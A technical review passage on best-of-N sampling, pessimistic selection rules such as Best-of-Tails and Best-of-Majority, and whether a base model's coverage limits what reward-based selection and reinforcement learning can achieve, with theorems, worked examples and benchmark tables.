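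Hsu and colleagues favour pessimism when many responses score near the maximum, because exponential weights can then sharply raise the coverage coefficient. They call this a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues' theorems use the term differently. In Hsu and colleagues' bound, however, the penalty for a larger coefficient is multiplied by the proxy's error $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and many samples, their heavy-tail formulas favour soft best-of-N, because its larger gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty. The right degree of pessimism therefore depends on the error as well as the tail, and the error cannot be determined from the scores.

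The linear weights are also less selective than the chi-squared rule, because they have no threshold. The weight at $\alpha=2$ is $1+\hat r/\lambda$, so a score of 1 gets at most twice the weight of a score of 0.5. In the three-response example, this limits true reward to 0.57 with unlimited samples, while the chi-squared policy reaches 0.88. Hsu and colleagues also write the chi-squared baseline without a threshold. If they ran it that way, their comparison understates how well that method can perform.

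The experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. Each run drew up to 1,024 responses from the 4,096 stored for each question, and was repeated ten times with each of four reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a test of following instructions, another reward model served as the true reward. The curves show best-of-N and soft best-of-N declining in some cases and the pessimistic baseline levelling off early. Best-of-Tails peaked higher than that baseline and avoided the decline.

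Estimating the tail adds almost no computation, but a developer must set $\lambda$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$. Hsu and colleagues set $\kappa_0$ to the median of $\hat\kappa$ across prompts in the question-answering tests. They warn that the estimate is noisy when $N$ is below 50, as it is in many practical uses of best-of-N, and that it can mislead when the scores form several clusters. The estimate also fails if a response gets exactly the maximum score, because the logarithm is then infinite.

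### Keeping only frequent answers

In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues proposed an early way to use agreement, which was to favour responses that resemble the rest of the batch. Yu and colleagues describe the method as limiting how far the selection moves from the base model, measured in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. They consider it impractical at larger $N$ because the computation grows with the square of $N$. Comparing every pair of responses takes about 2,000 comparisons when $N$ is 64 and 34 million when $N$ is 8,192.

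Best-of-Majority, by Di and colleagues, needs less computation when responses end in answers that a program can match. It counts how often each answer appears among the $N$ samples, discards those below a frequency threshold $\tau$, and submits the $k$ remaining answers with the highest reward. The submission is judged by its best answer. The threshold removes rare answers even when they score highly, on the assumption that the reward model was trained on too few such answers for the score to be reliable.

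Suppose that one answer is uniquely best, the model gives it with probability $1/C$, and $\tau=3/(4C)$. Di and colleagues proved that the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon^2}{k}}\right)+O\!\left(C\,e^{-N/(32C)}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the proxy's error on the best answer.

With enough samples, the best answer almost certainly passes the filter, and every answer that passes has reference probability of at least $1/(4C)$. If the best answer is not among the $k$ submitted, all $k$ have a proxy reward at least as high as its own. Their squared errors, weighted by reference probability, add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$. Since each weight is at least $1/(4C)$, the unweighted squared errors add up to at most $4C\varepsilon^2$, so at least one of the $k$ answers has an error of at most $\sqrt{4C\varepsilon^2/k}$. That answer's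 true reward is close to the best answer's. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this error is at most 0.32 for one submission and 0.16 for four.

No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor if $C\ge2k$ and enough samples are available. In the proof, $2k$ answers have the same probability and the same score, but only one is truly best, so an algorithm that submits $k$ of them misses the best one in at least half of the possible cases. Majority voting alone can do much worse, because $k$ mediocre answers may all be more common than the best one. Its regret can then stay constant however many samples it draws, even when a perfect reward model is available.

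For a single submission, the guarantee is no better than that of best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike with best-of-N, drawing more samples does no harm once $\tau$ is set. But $\tau$ depends on how often the model gives the best answer, which a developer doesn't know in advance. The sample size in the theorem is also large. It is about 1,300 for $C=10$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and one submission, even though ten samples contain the best answer about 65% of the time.

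Di and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. The table shows accuracy with 500 samples per problem on MATH-500 and on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems.

| Method | MATH-500, $k=1$ | MATH-500, $k=10$ | AIME24, $k=1$ | AIME24, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
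| Best-of-Majority, $\tau=0.3\%$ | 86.0% | 90.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\tau=0.5\%$ | 86.8% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\tau=1.5\%$ | 87.4% | 89.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

On MATH-500, majority voting accounts for most of the improvement over best-of-N. On AIME24, voting does badly, and Best-of-Majority with a low threshold does slightly better than best-of-N, a difference of one problem out of 30. Raising the threshold to 1.5% removes correct answers along with wrong ones, and accuracy with ten submissions falls by 13 percentage points. The method fails this way whenever the correct answer is rarer than the threshold.

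When Di and colleagues increased $N$ from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, best-of-N tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority changed little from $N=200$ onwards. They used a higher threshold at $N=100$ than at the other values of $N$.

### Whether any rule beats a well-chosen N

Of these rules, caution has the clearest numerical advantage in experiments over best-of-N at its best $N$, 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, but that result comes from one base model and a weak reward model. On the other two tasks, caution and best-of-N differ by about one point when each uses its best $N$, which is within the uncertainty. At $N=512$ on BIG-Bench Hard, caution is clearly below the peak of best-of-N. The table for Best-of-Majority compares methods at a fixed $N$, so it does not show whether Best-of-Majority beats best-of-N when each uses its best $N$. Huang and colleagues found that their pessimistic rule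 and best-of-N performed similarly after tuning both.

Direct comparisons between the newer rules are limited. Yu and colleagues found that caution lost less accuracy at large $N$ on GSM8K than the chi-squared rule, soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson. Combining caution with any of the others was about as stable as using it alone. Di and colleagues found that Best-of-Majority did better than soft best-of-N on MATH-500 for every $k$ they tried. These tests do not compare caution, Best-of-Tails and Best-of-Majority with one another.

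The three-response example shows why no rule is likely to be best in general. Several rules beat best-of-17 there, but only because the top-scoring response is flawed. If we swap the true rewards of the two rarer responses, the top-scoring one becomes good and the one with score 0.9 becomes flawed. The scores and frequencies don't change, so every rule based on them makes the same choices. The table gives the average true reward in both cases, with unlimited samples for the last four rules.

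| Rule | Top-scoring response is flawed | Top-scoring response is good |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-17 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Best-of-1000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft best-of-N, calibrated, $b=11$ | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Chi-squared, $\beta=0.041$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Top tenth | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-Majority, $\tau=5\%$ | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Every row adds up to 1 because each response's true rewards in the two cases sum to 1. If the two cases are equally likely, no rule based on scores and frequencies does better than a single sample, for any $N$. To expect an improvement, a developer needs some reason to think that one case is more common. Caution and Best-of-Majority assume that unusual or rare responses with high scores are usually mistakes, which is plausible for a weak reward model but wrong for a hard problem that the base model seldom solves.

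So a developer needs some information about true reward to choose $N$ reliably. That information can be imprecise, since in the original example any $N$ from 9 to 30 stays within about 0.04 of the maximum. Labels on a sample of similar prompts may therefore be enough to find a good $N$, provided they include the highest-scoring responses. The developer can use the same labels to test whether caution or a frequency threshold improves on that $N$.

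## Whether the base model's coverage is a hard limit

If the base model gives good responses to a prompt with total probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ draws on average to get the first one. A method that only selects among the model's samples can't reduce this number, however good its reward model is.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, with a perfect reward model, best-of-N misses the best responses with probability at most $C/N$. Here $C$ is the average of $1/p$ over prompts, and $p$ is the probability that a single sample from the base model is a best response. The hardest prompts dominate this average. If $p$ is one half on half the prompts and one in a thousand on the rest, a single sample succeeds about 25% of the time, but $C$ is 501.

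A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so coverage limits which responses a developer can find with a practical number of samples. This limit applies when the samples are drawn independently from one model with one prompt. A method may get around it by training the model, changing the prompt or using feedback on unfinished responses, but researchers disagree about how much these methods can add.

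### Exploration instead of coverage

Huang and colleagues proved that, for some classes of models, the number of samples needed for sharpening must grow with the coverage of the most probable response. Their exploration theorem shows that XPO, an algorithm Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, can avoid this dependence when the class has more structure. In each round, XPO samples two responses from the current policy, compares their rewards and refits the policy. A bonus in the training objective favors responses whose rewards the policy cannot yet predict.

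When the reward is the base model's log-probability, the number of samples XPO needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\mathrm{SEC}(\Pi)\,\log|\Pi|}{\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2}.$$

As in the earlier results on sharpening, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the best response beats all others, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ set the required accuracy. The sequential extrapolation coefficient of the model class $\Pi$, written $\mathrm{SEC}(\Pi)$, replaces the coverage coefficient. Roughly, it measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier responses can still be wrong about a new one. In the worst case it is as large as a coverage coefficient, and then exploration gives no benefit.

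It is small for linear softmax models, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ features of the response and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The coefficient is then about $d$, while the coverage coefficient can be exponential in $d$.

For example, suppose a response consists of 50 independent yes-or-no choices, and the model picks the likelier option two thirds of the time in each. The most probable response has probability $(2/3)^{50}$, about one in 640 million, so best-of-N would need hundreds of millions of draws to find it. But each response's log-probability is a constant plus a sum of 50 contributions, one from each choice. The log-probabilities of 51 suitably varied responses are enough to work out all the contributions, and therefore the most probable response. Greedy decoding would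 also solve this example, but the theorem covers features that do not correspond to single tokens.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The base model must be a linear softmax model with fairly small weights, its best response must have a clear margin, and the learner must know the features. Huang and colleagues call the result stylized, since anyone who knew $\theta$ could sharpen the model by multiplying $\theta$ by a large number. The algorithm does not know $\theta$, but it can query the base model's probability of any text, including text it did not sample.

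### What exploration still costs

The theorem counts only queries to the model, not the computation needed to choose them. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish the number of reward labels an algorithm uses from the number of responses it samples. They study an external reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and let $C_\infty$ be the uniform coverage coefficient of the best policy under that penalty.

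Exploration can make the number of labels needed independent of coverage. XPO, for example, needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Online DPO, which samples from its current policy without an exploration bonus, can need about $\min\{C_\infty,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ labels.

The number of samples is different. Foster and colleagues proved that, with $R_{\max}=1$, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses may need at least a constant times

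$$\min\big\{C_\infty,\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2d/2}\big\}$$

samples, even if it can sample from every model in the class. In the proof, one hidden response has a high reward. The algorithm can draw from the base model until that response appears, which takes about $C_\infty$ draws. Otherwise it must guess weights $\theta$ that point almost exactly towards the hidden response, and the number of guesses required grows exponentially with $d$.

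This does not contradict the exploration theorem, which assumes the learner knows the features of every response from the start. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. That is closer to the situation of a developer, who cannot list all possible proofs.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs close to the fewest possible reward labels and samples. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but gets reward labels for a pair only when the two responses differ in a way that the labelled pairs do not yet cover. It then fits a reward model to the labels, samples from the policy that is best under this model, labels those samples and refits. The number of labels depends on $d$ and the number of samples on $C_\infty$. The saving in labels matters when each one requires an expert or a slow proof checker, but the algorithm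 still has to find the good responses by sampling.

Feedback on partial responses can also reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. Only one complete sample in $10^{20}$ succeeds on average, but if a checker can confirm each step before the model moves on, the whole proof takes about 200 step-length draws on average. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for an algorithm that explores token by token. It requires coverage of the next token instead of the whole response, provided that an ordinary token-by-token model can represent the best policy and that the value of a partial response is linear in known features. For most reasoning tasks, the main difficulty is learning to estimate that value.

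### How next-token training produces coverage

A base model learns to predict text, and nobody trains it directly to cover good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it may cover them anyway. For a data distribution $\pi$ and a trained model $\hat\pi$, their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

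the share of the data distribution that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. It is never smaller than the $\mathcal E_M$ divergence with $M=N$. They show that a small coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well on pass-or-fail tasks.

Training minimises cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. This gives only a weak guarantee on coverage, $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, it reaches 10 for a 1,000-token response, and the bound then guarantees 90% coverage only for $N$ above $10^{43}$.

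Chen and colleagues prove that models trained by maximum likelihood do much better than this. If a model gives a training text $1/N$ of its true probability, that text alone lowers the model's log-likelihood by $\log N$ relative to the true distribution. A model that does this to many texts cannot have the highest likelihood. The resulting bound on the coverage profile barely depends on the length of the training texts, and for simple model classes it is inversely proportional to their number.

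KL divergence and coverage can differ greatly. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1% and a model learns from 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that the data contain no heads. If so, the model gives heads probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model fails to cover only heads, which make up 0.1% of outcomes.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment on graph reasoning, where the final KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length while coverage did not change. KL divergence also poorly predicted which checkpoint would do best with many samples, because coverage sometimes worsened as KL divergence improved. They caution that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, and prove that normalising the gradients removes it.

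The theory assumes that the training data already contain good responses at a reasonable rate, and that the model class can represent the data distribution. The coin example shows why the first condition matters. The model missed the rare outcome, and on a hard problem the only good response may be rare. Pre-training therefore explains good coverage of ordinary mathematics better than it explains coverage of a proof unlike anything in the data.

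### The evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Researchers test coverage with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. It is the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect selector. To reduce noise, they draw $n\ge k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk,$$

the probability that a random subset of $k$ contains a correct one. With one correct sample in ten and $k=5$, this is one half.

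A real selector falls short of the base model's coverage. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. One attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and eight attempts included a correct repair for 79.0%. Using a model to select among the eight attempts solved 76.4%.

Pass@k and single-sample accuracy can rank two models differently. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average single-sample accuracy rises from 10.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

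Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared base or instruction-tuned models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them at large $k$. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. The problems are competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH.

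| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 competition problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved. Models trained with five other algorithms also scored within about two points of the base model on pass@256 for the new Omni-MATH problems.

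Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes correct responses more frequent without adding new ways to reason. However, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the base model at every $k$, presumably because those solutions added coverage that the base model lacked.

They also report that the base model assigns a high average probability per token to the trained model's solutions. This is weaker support, because it comes from two problems and because a solution can have a high average probability per token and still be extremely improbable as a whole.

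### How lucky guesses distort the test

Checking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models give more varied answers. In a later AIME experiment, 16 samples from a base model contained 9.4 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 after reinforcement learning.

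Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model also solved 25 and had at least one sound solution for 23. For AIME, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six.

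So guesses do not explain most of the base model's successes, although these checks cover few problems. The programming results support the same conclusion, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. But Stroebl and colleagues showed that weak tests can accept wrong programs, so those scores may also be slightly inflated.

### The case that training can go further

Standard reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem until the model samples a correct response. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this keeps such training within the base model's range, and that a curriculum can extend that range. A curriculum starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones.

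Suppose a problem needs two techniques, and the base model uses each correctly 1% of the time, independently. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so a training batch of eight responses almost never contains a success. If training on easier problems first raises each rate to 50%, the model solves the hard problem a quarter of the time, and 90% of batches contain a success.

Whether this counts as discovery depends on $k$. At $k=256$, the base model almost always fails and the trained model almost always succeeds, but at $k=50{,}000$ both succeed. For a developer who can run only hundreds of attempts, the trained model has a new ability, even if the base model could have succeeded with many more. A base model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so those failures do not show that it lacks the ability.

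Part of the loss at large $k$ may also come from the training algorithm. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can destroy good coverage. In their construction, the base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Training then drives that response's probability down exponentially, although average reward rises throughout, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

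This happens because REINFORCE raises the scores of common good responses faster than those of rare ones. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and 100 worthless ones share the remaining third. The first small update raises the scores of both the best and the decent response, but it raises the decent one's so much more that the best response loses probability.

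A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy also permits the collapse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead recommend penalising distance from a recent version of the policy and updating that version regularly. They prove that, for linear softmax models, this method finds a near-optimal policy, and that the number of samples and training steps it needs depends on the base model's coverage. The method preserves that coverage, but the guarantee is weak if the coverage was poor to begin with.

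The theorem only partly explains what Yue and colleagues saw. With pass-or-fail rewards and a single prompt, average reward is the probability of a correct response, so it cannot rise while coverage falls. Their trained models must therefore have lost coverage on some problems while improving on others.

### Whether power sampling can replace reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only made the base model's favourite responses more frequent, sampling from the power distribution should do the same without training. The sampler of Karan and Du, which rewrites a draft from a random point onward, came close on standard benchmarks. If the new ending comes from the base model itself, the sampler accepts it with probability

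$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{new}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{old}}\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\}.$$

At $\alpha=4$, the sampler always accepts a draft that is more probable than the current one, and it accepts a draft half as probable with probability 1/8. It keeps the beginnings of promising drafts, so it can find a probable response faster than independent sampling can.

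The repeated rewriting is slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many drafts in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times as fast, with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by rewriting mainly at the few points where the next token is uncertain, because most of the difference between the power distribution and the base model occurs there.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported a harder test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised single-sample accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not reliably beat greedy decoding on AIME. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model.

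Power sampling also seemed to reduce coverage. With eight samples per problem, it solved 400 of the 500 MATH problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Ordinary sampling solved ten problems that power sampling missed, and power sampling solved only two that ordinary sampling missed. This is expected from a method that makes probable answers more probable, including wrong ones. Some of the failure on AIME may be due to the sampler, though, since nearly twice as many power-sampled responses as ordinary ones ended without an answer.

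Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write each response but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain. Using the base model's top choice at those points instead gave an accuracy of 14.7%, compared with 18.4%. The trained model's choices therefore contain information that the base model's preferences do not.

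Pass@k shows what happened to coverage:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base with about 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one at $k=256$, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. The mixture outperforms the trained model there by a margin that is just statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not significant.

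These results help to separate two claims that people often express in the same words: that reinforcement learning only amplifies the responses the base model finds most probable, and that it mostly amplifies correct responses the base model can produce. The first is false because correctness rewards can favour a response that the base model ranks low, but the second may still be true. Zhang and colleagues stress that their experiment does not show that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

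### Changing the prompt

Coverage depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer can sometimes improve it without training. The method in *Best-of-Better-N* (mid-2026) retrieves high-reward examples related to the query, adds them to the prompt, and generates the candidates from that prompt.

Suppose a model writes in a careful style 0.1% of the time, succeeds half the time when it does, and otherwise always fails. Its success rate is 0.05%. If examples in the prompt make it write carefully 80% of the time, its success rate rises to 40%. Reranking a small batch drawn without those examples could not achieve this, because the batch would rarely contain a success.

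Small changes to the context can affect a base model's performance. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and pass@16 from 30% to 35%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

Other methods build the context as they go. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (Zuo, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) first answers the easy questions in a test set, then uses those answers as examples for the rest. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) puts summaries of earlier attempts in the prompt and labels each as correct or incorrect. *EMO* (2026) changes the context between attempts and adjusts token probabilities. In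 seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, its five candidates included a correct answer more often than nine ordinary samples produced with equivalent computation.

The comparison in *EMO* is the most direct evidence here that changing the distribution a model samples from can work better than drawing more samples on the same budget. It doesn't show how widely this holds, because retrieval needs good solutions to related problems, and these may not exist for problems near the limit of what anyone can solve.

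### What proofs of open theorems show

By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that had been open for decades, so they could not have copied the proofs from their training data. These successes show that models can do more than reproduce solutions people have already written. They are consistent with the coverage argument, because a base model can give a small probability to an unwritten proof that combines known steps in a new way.

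The strongest case for coverage as a limit is that a search can succeed even when $p$ is very small, as long as a proof checker makes selection reliable. If a system finds a valid proof once in a million attempts, a few million attempts will almost certainly produce one, and a famous theorem may justify that much computation. Success after such a search is compatible with the $1/p$ rule. Open problems that a system tried and failed to solve attract less attention, and they may be the ones where its coverage is too low.

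The strongest argument against a hard limit is that sampling whole proofs is not a realistic way to search for a long one. A system can test a lemma, read the checker's error message, keep what works and put it in the next prompt. In the 20-step example, this reduces the search from $10^{20}$ attempts to about 200. The base model's coverage of the complete proof then hardly matters, but the model must still be able to produce each step given the earlier ones.

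We can't tell from a published proof which of these accounts is right. To find out, a laboratory would have to report the number of attempts and run the same search with the base model. If the base model also succeeded, but needed more attempts, then reinforcement learning had mainly made the search more efficient. If it failed, testing it on each lemma separately would show whether it lacked a necessary step or was only unlikely to put all the steps together.

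The controlled experiments cannot settle whether the base model's coverage is a hard limit for frontier systems. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained or tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on short competition problems, and with far less reinforcement learning than a leading laboratory can run. Their results are good evidence that ordinary training of such models adds little coverage at a few hundred attempts per problem, but weak evidence about training that runs much longer, adapts the difficulty of its problems or gives feedback at every step.
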